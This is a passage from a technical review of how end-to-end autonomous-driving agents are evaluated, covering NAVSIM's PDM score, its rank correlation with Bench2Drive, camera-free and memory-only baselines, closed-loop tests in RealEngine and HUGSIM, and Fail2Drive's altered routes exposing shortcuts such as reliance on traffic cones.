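NAVSIM, which makes each agent commit to one four-second plan, does not measure the distance to a human driver's path at all. It simulates the plan and calculates a PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same kind of score to choose between its own candidate plans. *NAVSIM* defines it as

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

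| Sub-score | Possible values | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | 0, ½ or 1 | 0 for hitting a road user, ½ for hitting a static object |
| DAC (drivable area compliance) | 0 or 1 | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area |
| TTC (time to collision) | 0 or 1 | 0 if the car comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision at its current speed and heading |
| C (comfort) | 0 or 1 | 0 if acceleration, jerk or similar values exceed fixed limits |
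| EP (ego progress) | 0 to 1 | Progress as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve |

A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 0.92. The same plan would score 0.50 if it had a near miss, and 0 if one corner of the car left the road. A car that safely stands still scores 7/12, or 0.58, but would get almost nothing under CARLA's driving score. The benchmark averages these values over all scenes, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

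*NAVSIM* compared the PDM score with the closed-loop results of 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners, which drove for 15 seconds at a time in the simulator nuPlan. The PDM score predicted these results better than an older score based on distance from the human's path, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of this agreement is by design, because the PDM score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, adds that the collision-related sub-scores were the hardest to match with the 15-second drives. A four-second plan contains no information about a collision that the agent would cause in the tenth second. The match improved when the drives lasted only four seconds.

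A newer version of NAVSIM goes some way towards testing recovery. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), it adds scenes in which the car starts from a shifted or rotated position. Codevilla and colleagues had raised their correlation with the same kind of data. The newer score also covers more rules, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it as

extended PDM score = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16,

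where the additions are driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TL), lane keeping (LK) and a further comfort measure (EC).

### NAVSIM compared with Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues tested whether the original PDM score, measured on real recordings, predicts how well a method drives in CARLA. They compared the rankings of eight published methods that had results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

| Method | PDM score | Rank | Driving score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
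|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the methods and ignores the distances between them, is therefore

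1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 0.905.

This correlation is strong but imprecise, because it is based on only eight methods. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.98. The agreement is strongest at the bottom of the table, where the three weakest methods have the same ranks on both tests. Among the four methods with the highest PDM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.60. Developers usually have to choose between strong candidates, and four methods provide hardly any evidence about how well PDM scores guide that choice.

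In the clearest reversal, SafeDrive beat VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM but scored 7 to 9 points lower than they did on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive was too cautious and lost points for driving slowly and running out of time. On NAVSIM, it had the best sub-scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but made less progress than SparseDriveV2 (84.3 compared with 88.6). Excessive caution doesn't explain their data well, though, and the cause of the reversal remains unclear. The driving scores in the table come from the protocol that omits the slow-driving penalty and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), which both scored higher on Bench2Drive.

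Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision sub-score. The lower correlation doesn't mean collisions are unimportant, because all eight methods had collision sub-scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which left little variation to correlate with the driving score.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.36 between driving score and displacement error, the average distance from the expert's path, across seven methods. However, the squared rank differences in their printed table add up to 64, which gives a correlation of 1 − (6 × 64) / (7 × 48), or −0.14. One method, TCP, has both the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without it the correlation becomes +0.37, which would mean that less accurate methods tended to drive better. With so few methods, none of these values differs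 reliably from zero. They support the conclusion that displacement error is a poor guide, but they can't establish how much better the PDM score is, especially as only three methods appear in both comparisons.

### Why the studies disagree

The most optimistic result comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used different amounts of computing power to train models of a single design on 447,000 hours of human driving. As computing power increased, both the prediction error on recordings and the number of failures when the models drove in a simulator fell smoothly. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

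Their definition of failure makes this agreement more likely. A 30-second drive failed if the model caused a collision, made much more progress than the human driver, or made much less. Two of these three conditions measure how closely the model imitates the human, as the training loss does. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found similar regularity with more conventional measures, including collisions and driving off the road. Its closed-loop results improved steadily with more training data for both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning, although the gains from cloning levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

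Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations because their models differed in architecture, size and training objective. Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as showing that the relationship does not hold across architectures, but the Waymo study tested only one architecture. A shared architecture is not enough for a high correlation, since Aich and colleagues did not find one among variants of a single agent.

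How well offline scores predict closed-loop driving seems to depend on how the models differ. More data and computing power tend to improve a model both on the expert's path and away from it, so the two scores rise together. The choice of cameras, or of how to balance the training data, can change how a model recovers from mistakes while hardly affecting its error on the expert's frames. For example, training without shifted views barely changed one CARLA agent's displacement error but made it drive much worse. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a smaller mismatch, in which adding a component that tracks the agent's beliefs about the scene raised its PDM score from 78.2 to 81.0 but improved its Bench2Drive results much more.

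Published methods differ in nearly everything, including network size and training data. A better-engineered method may well do better on both benchmarks, which would produce a high correlation even if the two scores measured different things. Aich and colleagues calculated the PDM score within CARLA and found that it predicted driving less well than their own measure. This does not contradict the 0.905 correlation, because they compared variants of TransFuser within CARLA, whereas the 0.905 comes from comparing finished systems across real recordings and CARLA. For similar reasons, Guan and colleagues recommend comparing results only within the same protocol.

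Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, compared even more similar models, using 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. The total offline score, which uses the PDM formula, rose with driving quality on Bench2Drive, as did the progress score. The sub-scores for collisions and time to collision correlated negatively with driving quality, so checkpoints that looked safer on recordings tended to drive worse. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because recorded road users do not react to the agent. A merge that relies on another driver slowing down looks like a collision on a recording but may work in the simulator. They give the sizes of these correlations only in a figure. All the checkpoints came from late in training, so random variation could also be part of the explanation.

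In this experiment, checkpoints with lower displacement error drove better. Across methods, the relationship can reverse. The finished iPad agent had a larger error than UniAD (0.97 metres compared with 0.73) but a much higher driving score (65.02 compared with 45.81). Displacement error also doesn't measure how an agent turns its prediction into driving commands. TCP, for example, predicts both a path and direct controls. Guo and colleagues list an error of 1.70 metres for two versions of TCP, but the standard version has a driving score of 40.70 and the version that follows the predicted path has 59.90.

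The same problem occurs outside driving. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) examined networks that predict the results of actions in simulated control tasks. On one task, changing a single setting increased both prediction error and closed-loop success. Models with similar error succeeded at different rates, and which one did better depended on the task.

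Even a well-validated score can become less reliable once developers train agents to maximize it. The iPad agent learns to predict the PDM score of each candidate plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the trained agent. A high score from such an agent may partly reflect weaknesses in the formula, such as the assumption that other road users don't react to the agent. A correlation between the score and closed-loop driving may therefore not hold for these agents if it was measured on agents that learned only by imitation.

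### Why a high correlation does not rule out a shortcut

A correlation describes differences between agents, so a shortcut that affects them all equally doesn't change it. Suppose all eight methods in the comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive followed traffic cones instead of recognizing roadworks, and each lost 30 points of driving score on routes without cones. Their order would stay the same, so the rank correlation with the PDM score would still be 0.905. The offline score would predict which agent did best without cones just as well as before, but it wouldn't show that all of them drove much worse. Shared shortcuts are likely in CARLA, where many agents learn from the same few experts and scenarios.

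The correlation can stay high when only one agent uses the shortcut. A straight line fitted to the eight methods predicts a driving score of about 79 for SafeDrive, which actually scored 67. Nothing suggests that a shortcut caused this gap, but a shortcut could lower an agent's score by that much without noticeably weakening the correlation. The correlation is therefore useful for choosing which of many agents to test in a simulator, but it provides little assurance about any one of them.

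The closed-loop test may also reward the shortcut, as happened with traffic cones and target points. Even an offline score that predicted those results perfectly would count both habits as good driving. Offline scores can also add flaws of their own. For example, an agent with no cameras can earn much of the PDM score.

Weighting by uncertainty does not solve this either. It gives more weight to frames where the network's predictions vary, but a network that has learned a simple rule about cones may give the same wrong answer every time. Its uncertainty would then be low where the shortcut fails. And if the recordings contain no roadworks without cones, the agent never makes this error on them, so no weighting can reveal it.

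## How high can an agent score without seeing the traffic?

Another way to find out what a driving score measures is to withhold information that good driving should require and see how much the score drops. A model without that information is a deprived baseline. If it scores well, another model's high score on the same test is not evidence that the other model used the information. Researchers have built planners without cameras for this purpose since 2023. In August 2026, one came within three points of its camera-based original on NAVSIM.

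### What a deprived baseline shows

The language model that Poliak and colleagues trained without premises was a deprived baseline. To build one, researchers usually choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test example, and train a model from scratch on what is left (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*).

Retraining a model without the input can reveal patterns that hiding the input from a finished model would miss. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave a language model the multiple-choice questions from two visual benchmarks without the images. At first it scored 24.2 out of 100 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench. After training on part of each benchmark, it scored 29.5 and 39.1 on the remaining questions. The first test alone would have missed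 the patterns in VSI-Bench's questions.

Even when the deprived model scores well, the full model may still use the missing information. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this on SNLI, where accuracy was 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. The study took 300 examples that a crude or deprived model had answered correctly and rewrote each premise so that the right answer changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. The full model was right in about 73% of these cases, so it had learned to use the premise even though the hypothesis alone was often enough. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later found that whether a model uses the full input depends on the task and the data.

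A low score from an agent that can't see the traffic doesn't show that the test is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues added a code word to each premise and each hypothesis in SNLI. One code word alone reveals nothing about the label, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

### Planners without cameras or traffic

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a planner called AD-MLP that receives only 21 numbers. These numbers describe the car's position and heading in four recent frames, its velocity and acceleration, and the navigation command. A small network uses them to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The predicted path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the most accurate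 camera-based planner in the comparison.

With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. The command helped partly because it came from the recording itself. "Turn left" meant that the human driver moved more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. AD-MLP's plans led to slightly more collisions than VAD's (0.19% compared with 0.14%), but the difference was only two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

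In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to using the past positions, because a human driver had produced them, not the planner. Their version without these positions still had an error of only 0.35 metres. They point out that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. The planner did worse on a new measure, how often a plan crosses the edge of the road. Its plans did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for a version of UniAD that also received ego status.

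Li and colleagues then gave blank images to a full model, VAD. Its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. These results are much stronger evidence that VAD planned mainly from its ego status than the success of a different planner without cameras was. The images still had some effect, since blank ones raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% (measured on a finer grid than in the earlier study). *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar test of a driving agent that processes both images and text. Replacing its camera images with contradictory scenes hardly changed its open-loop or closed-loop scores.

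*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests a planner on nuPlan that receives no information about other road users. The planner, PDM-Open, is given the car's recent motion and the centreline of its route for the next 120 metres. It had the best open-loop score of the planners compared, 86 out of 100, but in closed loop it scored only 50 among recorded traffic and 54 when the traffic reacted. A car-following rule more than twenty years old scored only 38 in open loop, but 76 and 77 in the same two closed-loop tests. In one scenario, the rule chose a different lane from the human driver, so its open-loop score was very low even though it drove safely. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors built up until it left the road.

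NAVSIM seemed to solve the problem by introducing the PDM score and removing scenes in which a car could simply continue at constant velocity. On NAVSIM, a simple network given only ego status scores 66.4, well below UniAD's 83.4.

### Replacing the cameras with memories

A planner given only ego status has no information about the traffic or where the road goes. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) separated the two by giving a planner information from earlier drives through the same place.

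The starting point was DrivoR, the agent from *Driving on Registers*. DrivoR compresses the images from four cameras into 64 vectors, called scene tokens. One part of the network uses these tokens and the ego status to propose paths, and another predicts the PDM sub-scores of each path so that the agent can choose the best.

Löwens and colleagues ran DrivoR's image network on the training drives and stored the resulting scene tokens with the car's position and heading. During a test, their version receives no images. It looks up as many as ten of the nearest stored scenes within 20 metres of the car, with at most one from each earlier drive. A small added network compresses each scene's 64 tokens to 8, taking into account where the scene lies relative to the car. The planner is trained further to use these tokens in place of those from the cameras.

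The planner's inputs can therefore indicate that the road bends, that a crosswalk lies ahead, and that this street is usually busy, but not whether anyone is on the crosswalk today or whether the light is red. Most of the memories come from drives several weeks before or after the test drive. The stored tokens contain traces of the vehicles and pedestrians present at the time. Compression removes some of these traces, and the rest reveal little about the current traffic.

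The table compares this version with the original and with one that has neither cameras nor memories. The NAVSIM rows show the PDM score and the extended PDM score, and the last row shows the driving score.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memory only | No cameras or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

Without cameras, the agent's score on NAVSIM v1 fell by 20.8 points, and memories recovered 18.2 of them. This memory-only version scored higher than several recent camera-based agents, including UniAD. A human driver scores 94.8 on this benchmark, so seeing the current traffic could add less than four points to the memory-only score before it matched a human's.

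### Why memories are enough on NAVSIM

The agent that could not see other vehicles avoided collisions almost as well as the camera version, with a sub-score of 98.3 compared with 99.0. It lost the most on progress, scoring 86.0 instead of 90.0. Löwens and colleagues found that it generally drove more cautiously, especially where dense traffic was likely. Over four seconds, a slower car meets fewer other road users. Caution also earned undeserved credit in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (2026), where a policy that always chose "slow" outperformed a scripted controller that used the geometry of the scene.

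The ego status also contains indirect information about the traffic. In most of the scenes where the memory-only agent stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the human driver had already begun to brake when the test started. The agent received this deceleration as an input, and its memory of the crosswalk also favored braking. Because agents in NAVSIM plan only once, it only had to continue a stop begun by a driver who could see the traffic.

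Löwens and colleagues also grouped the scenes by traffic type. The memory-only version scored 2.7 points lower than the camera version in scenes with a vehicle ahead, and slightly higher in scenes where a vehicle merged (92.2 compared with 91.5, across 135 scenes). The two versions' scores did not differ clearly in any group.

They gave the planner a detailed map instead of memories to find out how much of the result came from road layout. It scored 86.6 on NAVSIM v1 and 40.8 on NAVSIM v2, so the map accounted for most of the improvement but not all. They suggest that memories also contain local habits, such as where traffic tends to be heavy. This is plausible, but part of the difference may arise because the map version needed a new encoder, whereas the memories came from the image network the planner had originally learned to use.

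### Bench2Drive

Memories helped much less on Bench2Drive. The agent starts each route from a standstill, so its initial ego status contains no information about the traffic, and it has to drive for much longer than four seconds. The memory-only version completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes on which a vehicle cuts in from a highway ramp, which the agent could complete by always slowing down before the ramp. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, it succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the camera version.

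The scores in the table understate the difficulty of driving without cameras, because Löwens and colleagues changed how the two versions without cameras chose a path. When these versions chose the path with the highest predicted score, they often never set off. Choosing the path with the most predicted progress instead raised the score from 26.6 to 34.7 for the memory-only version and from 0.5 to 11.6 for the version with neither cameras nor memory. The change did not improve the camera version, so they did not use it there.

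These results also depend on the navigation hint. On Bench2Drive, DrivoR received a command rather than a target point. The sensorless car of Aghajanzadeh and colleagues steered towards target points and scored well above 34.7 on a small subset of the routes. An agent that can't see the traffic could therefore probably score higher than 34.7 on Bench2Drive.

### The same scenes in open and closed loop

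NAVSIM and Bench2Drive differ in too many ways to show that closed-loop testing causes the larger drop. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2025) allow a better comparison with *RealEngine*, a simulator they built from NAVSIM recordings. It reconstructs the street in three dimensions and renders what the car's sensors would register from any position. Researchers can therefore score an agent's plan on a recorded scene, then let the same agent drive through that scene and replan as it goes. Both tests use the PDM score.

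Löwens and colleagues ran their NAVSIM agents in RealEngine without further training.

| RealEngine test | Cameras | Memory only | No cameras or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| Closed loop, recorded traffic | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| Closed loop, added hazards | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Closed loop, two copies of the agent | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |

In open loop, the memory-only version did as well as the camera version. In closed loop it fell 16 points behind, although the streets and recorded traffic were the same and the test was just as short. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to the ego status, which includes the car's speed and acceleration. At the first step, these come from a human who could see the traffic. After that, they result from the agent's own driving, so they no longer contain information about what the human saw. An agent that copies its own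 last action has the same problem.

When the researchers added hazards, such as a vehicle blocking the lane, the memory-only version did worse even than the version without memories. Collisions account for most of its loss. On NAVSIM, it had made far more progress than the version without memories (86.0 compared with 62.8), so perhaps knowing the lane but not what was in it made it drive into obstacles that a more hesitant agent would not have reached.

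These tests are small. The first two rows come from 14 cases. Each case can change the average by up to seven points, so as few as three could account for the 16-point gap. The test with added hazards has 21 cases.

DrivoR's camera version gained little from its cameras on NAVSIM, but on RealEngine the same version scored almost twice as high as the memory-only version when hazards appeared. The NAVSIM result therefore does not show that DrivoR ignores traffic. The camera version had apparently learned to respond to other road users, but NAVSIM contained few situations where this helped.

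### When closed-loop driving is not enough

HUGSIM is another fully closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets. The agent makes a new plan every quarter of a second, and some runs of the memory-only version lasted 56 seconds. That version scored 32.2, compared with 36.4 for the camera version and 29.1 for the version with neither cameras nor memories. This suggests that driving in closed loop is not enough to expose missing perception.

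Löwens and colleagues suggest that the scenarios require little interaction. All 87 come from 12 mostly straight routes in nuScenes. A long closed-loop test lets an agent's errors build up, but it penalizes the agent for not seeing traffic only if some of that traffic requires a response. They recommend adding road users that force the agent to respond, as RealEngine does.

The gap may also be small because the camera version used its cameras badly in unfamiliar surroundings. None of the three versions had trained on nuScenes, and on the medium scenarios the camera version scored only 18.0, while the memory-only version scored 19.0. On the 19 scenarios rated hard, however, the camera version was clearly ahead, with 32.0 compared with 17.1.

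HUGSIM scores also depend on the version of the evaluation program. *Driving on Registers* reported an average of 35.7 for DrivoR, but *MORE* (2026) reported 28.1, using a corrected program and 436 scenarios. That 7.6-point difference is larger than the 4.2-point gap between the camera and memory-only versions.

### Could the agents have memorized the streets?

NAVSIM's training and test drives mostly take place on the same streets. The camera version might therefore score well because it memorized those locations during training, rather than because it can interpret images of unfamiliar roads.

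Löwens and colleagues tested this by removing all the Pittsburgh data from training and evaluating the camera version only in Pittsburgh. Its score on NAVSIM v2 rose from 39.0 to 42.7, even with about 20% less training data. They did the same with two CARLA towns on Bench2Drive, and the driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. DrivoR's scores are therefore unlikely to come from memorized locations. The camera version can see the layout of an unfamiliar road, the kind of information the memory-only version has to look up.

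Another result fits this explanation. When the researchers gave the planner both cameras and memories, its NAVSIM v1 score stayed at 93.7, so the memories seem to contain little that the cameras don't already provide.

The finding may not apply to every agent, so researchers should repeat the check for each one. PlanT 2.0 did much worse in Town13 when its training data left that town out, though less varied data may explain part of the drop. Testing on new streets also does not make NAVSIM more demanding, since an agent can read the layout of a new street and still ignore its traffic.

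### How far the results extend

All the memory experiments use one architecture. This matters little for NAVSIM, because one agent is enough to show that a high score is possible without seeing the traffic, and a better design could only raise the memory-only score. The method requires accurate positions and repeated drives through the same places, but not many drives. With only one memory per scene, the agent still scored 89.8 on NAVSIM v1.

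The Bench2Drive result is less certain. Löwens and colleagues had to adapt DrivoR to CARLA themselves, and their camera version's driving score of 61.0 is far below the 95 that Nguyen and colleagues reached. The memory-only version would trail a stronger camera agent by more. But its low score may be partly due to the weak planner it shares with the camera version, so that score is not a reliable upper limit for memory-only agents on Bench2Drive.

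A low score without cameras also doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on the cameras. Without cameras, an agent that only reacts to traffic cones would do badly at roadworks, and so would one that recognizes a blocked lane. The 26-point drop on Bench2Drive shows that the current scene matters there, but not whether the version with cameras responds to the right things in it.

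## What happens when a familiar scenario is altered?

When the roadworks in a benchmark have cones, as they did in training, an agent that reacts to the cones gets the same score as one that reacts to the blocked lane. Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues published in April 2026, adds routes on which the two agents would act differently.

### 100 pairs of routes

The 200 routes are in CARLA's Town13, average 219 metres in length, and are grouped in pairs. The familiar route in each pair has a standard CARLA scenario or nothing special, and the altered route changes one thing. Both routes have the same location and traffic, so neither of these can explain a lower score on the altered route.

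The changes come from 17 new scenario classes. In three, the agent has to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, such as roadworks with some parts missing. Five require it to brake for something unfamiliar, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian, or a car ahead that brakes with its brake lights off. Four require behaviour that CARLA's standard scenarios rarely or never require, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The remaining five add something irrelevant, such as roadworks beside the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop, and the agent should keep driving. The rules forbid training on any of the new routes, scenarios or objects, but allow pretraining on other data.

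Besides the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR), Gerstenecker and colleagues report their harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR). On the altered routes, PlanT 2.0 had a driving score of 73.3 and a success rate of 58.0%, so its harmonic mean was 64.8. A harmonic mean of zero means that the agent succeeded on no route, though it may still have reached its destinations. For example, an agent that hits a static obstacle on every route but reaches every destination has a driving score of 65 and a success rate of 0, so its harmonic mean is 0.

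### How far the scores fell

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned agents. HiP-AD, Orion and SimLingo are new here. HiP-AD and Orion use six cameras, and SimLingo uses one. Orion and SimLingo contain pretrained language models. Each agent drove every route with three evaluation seeds, which change the run but not the trained network.

| Agent | Bench2Drive driving score | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on altered routes (%) | Relative drop (%) | Harmonic mean, familiar → altered |
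|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 | 41.2 → 33.9 |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 52.5 → 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 | 72.4 → 61.5 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 | 80.9 → 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 | 80.8 → 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 | 86.4 → 64.8 |
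| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 | 96.3 → 94.6 |

The learned agents' success rates fell by 22.8% on average. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. The average loss was 15.0 percentage points.

A relative drop is a poor measure of robustness for weak agents, whose scores are already low and have little room to fall. Orion's success rate fell the least, but Orion still failed on more than half of the altered routes. UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84% when it had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, but only to 13.0. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore kept only the four agents that scored above 70 on the familiar routes for their detailed analysis.

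The familiar routes are also harder for some agents than for others. TCP's driving score is 59.9 on Bench2Drive, 24.7 on Fail2Drive's familiar routes and 24.5 on the altered ones. HiP-AD's score fell 12.7 points from Bench2Drive to the familiar routes, and only another 7.0 on the altered ones. The cause of the drop from Bench2Drive to the familiar routes is unclear, because the two benchmarks use different places and a different mix of scenarios. If the altered routes had been compared only with Bench2Drive, that drop would have been attributed to the alterations.

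PlanT 2.0 led on the familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the altered ones. On Bench2Drive, TransFuser++ had the lowest score of the four strongest agents. Its lead over PlanT 2.0 on the altered routes is about three successful routes in 100, which a different set of routes could easily reverse. PlanT 2.0's drop of 27 percentage points is much larger, and poor perception can't explain it because the agent is privileged.

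The next table gives the relative drop, in percent, in the harmonic mean for each group of scenarios. A minus sign means the score rose.

| What the altered route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | 46.6 | 64.2 | 43.9 | 59.7 | 53.6 |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | 27.1 | 32.2 | 30.6 | 44.4 | 33.6 |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
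| Ignoring something irrelevant | −4.1 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 13.7 | 4.4 |

All four agents generalized braking to unfamiliar objects fairly well. They were much worse at steering around those objects, and worst when they had to do something they had not seen the expert do.

### Roadworks, walls and pedestrians

PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 at standard roadworks to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. The frozen-scene experiments had already suggested that the agent relied on the cones, but this time it was driving and could have corrected itself. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the warning sign instead. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ had learned the LiDAR pattern of standard roadworks, since SimLingo, which has no LiDAR, fell only from 76 to 56. This comparison is weak evidence that the LiDAR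 is responsible, because the two agents also differ in their networks and training.

With arbitrary objects in the lane, TransFuser++ scored 22.8 and the other three agents scored between 11 and 12. In one example, the obstacle is clearly visible in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, but the agent's detector did not mark it. Many of these objects come from the same source as CARLA's own, so Gerstenecker and colleagues doubt that an unusual visual style explains the failures. When ordinary cars were parked at odd angles, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often detected them as if they were parked at CARLA's standard angle, though TransFuser++ sometimes got past them anyway.

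In another scenario, a large wall stands across the road for 60 seconds and then disappears. All four agents' scores fell from about 100 to 0. Four of the five walls carry a photograph of a road, and SimLingo planned its path along the photographed road and identified a vehicle there. The photographs can't fully explain the failures, because the agents also failed at the fifth wall, which is plain brick, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images.

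Trucks, vans or hay bales can also block the whole road. In these scenes, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%, the largest drop among the four agents, and TransFuser++'s fell by 26.7%, the smallest. In one scene, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed.

SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, and it hit them in 87% of runs. It planned to slow down, but the text it generated often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The agents typically followed the pedestrians too closely and hit them when they paused.

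In the braking scenarios, where performance dropped less, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, apparently because long legs look more like a pedestrian's. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when the vehicle ignoring their right of way was an ordinary car instead of an emergency vehicle, the only kind that does so in CARLA's standard scenarios.

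With snow or stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. The agent still recognized the signs, but it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

PlanT 2.0 swerved in response to a single mailbox on the centreline and made a full detour around roadworks in the next lane. Its score stayed fairly high because an unnecessary detour lowers the score only if it leads to an infraction. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% slower on these altered routes, so the scores understate how strongly both agents reacted to irrelevant objects.

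### When is a drop evidence of a shortcut?

An altered route may be harder than the original, so a lower score on it is evidence of a shortcut only if an agent following the intended rule would have kept its score.

The rule-based expert's harmonic mean fell by only 1.7%, which shows that a car can complete the altered routes. But the expert is privileged, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios, so its result doesn't show that these routes are as easy as the familiar ones for an agent that has to recognize the obstacle and work out what to do.

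Some pairs control for difficulty better than others. When the new route has a wall, a fully blocked road or pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route has no scenario. The 53.6% drop for new behaviour therefore largely compares an emergency with an uneventful drive, and even a competent driver would probably do somewhat worse in the emergency. CARLA's standard scenarios also contain no example of waiting for a blocked road to clear, so the agents may have lacked experience rather than followed a misleading cue. Driving into a wall is a serious failure either way, but it doesn't show which proxy, if any, the agents relied on.

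Some other changes take away information that a good driver would use. Brake lights are a legitimate sign that the car ahead is slowing down, and a pig is lower and harder to see than an adult. Removing the warning sign also leaves less for a sensor to detect. TransFuser++ was already failing most of the time at standard roadworks, so its fall to zero is weaker evidence.

The test that removed the cones gives the best evidence for a shortcut. PlanT 2.0 failed to avoid the obstacle, even though it still blocked the lane, required the same detour, and the agent received the exact position of every object. The agent also swerved for a mailbox that was placed like a cone but wasn't in its way. A rule about cones would explain both errors. Greater difficulty could explain the first but not the second, because driving straight on is easier than swerving. Replacing the emergency vehicle with another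 car is also a fairly clean test of PlanT 2.0, since the replacement crosses the junction in the same way.

Each of these results comes from only a few routes, because the 100 pairs are split among 17 classes, or about six pairs per class. Removing the cones is also only one of several changes to roadworks. The cone result is convincing mainly because it agrees with the frozen-scene experiments.

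Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, but they argue that an agent must be robust in CARLA to be robust on real roads. This is reasonable for agents trained in CARLA, though less obvious for an agent trained on real images, which might fail in the simulator only because the graphics look unlike those images.

### Changing the object but not the task

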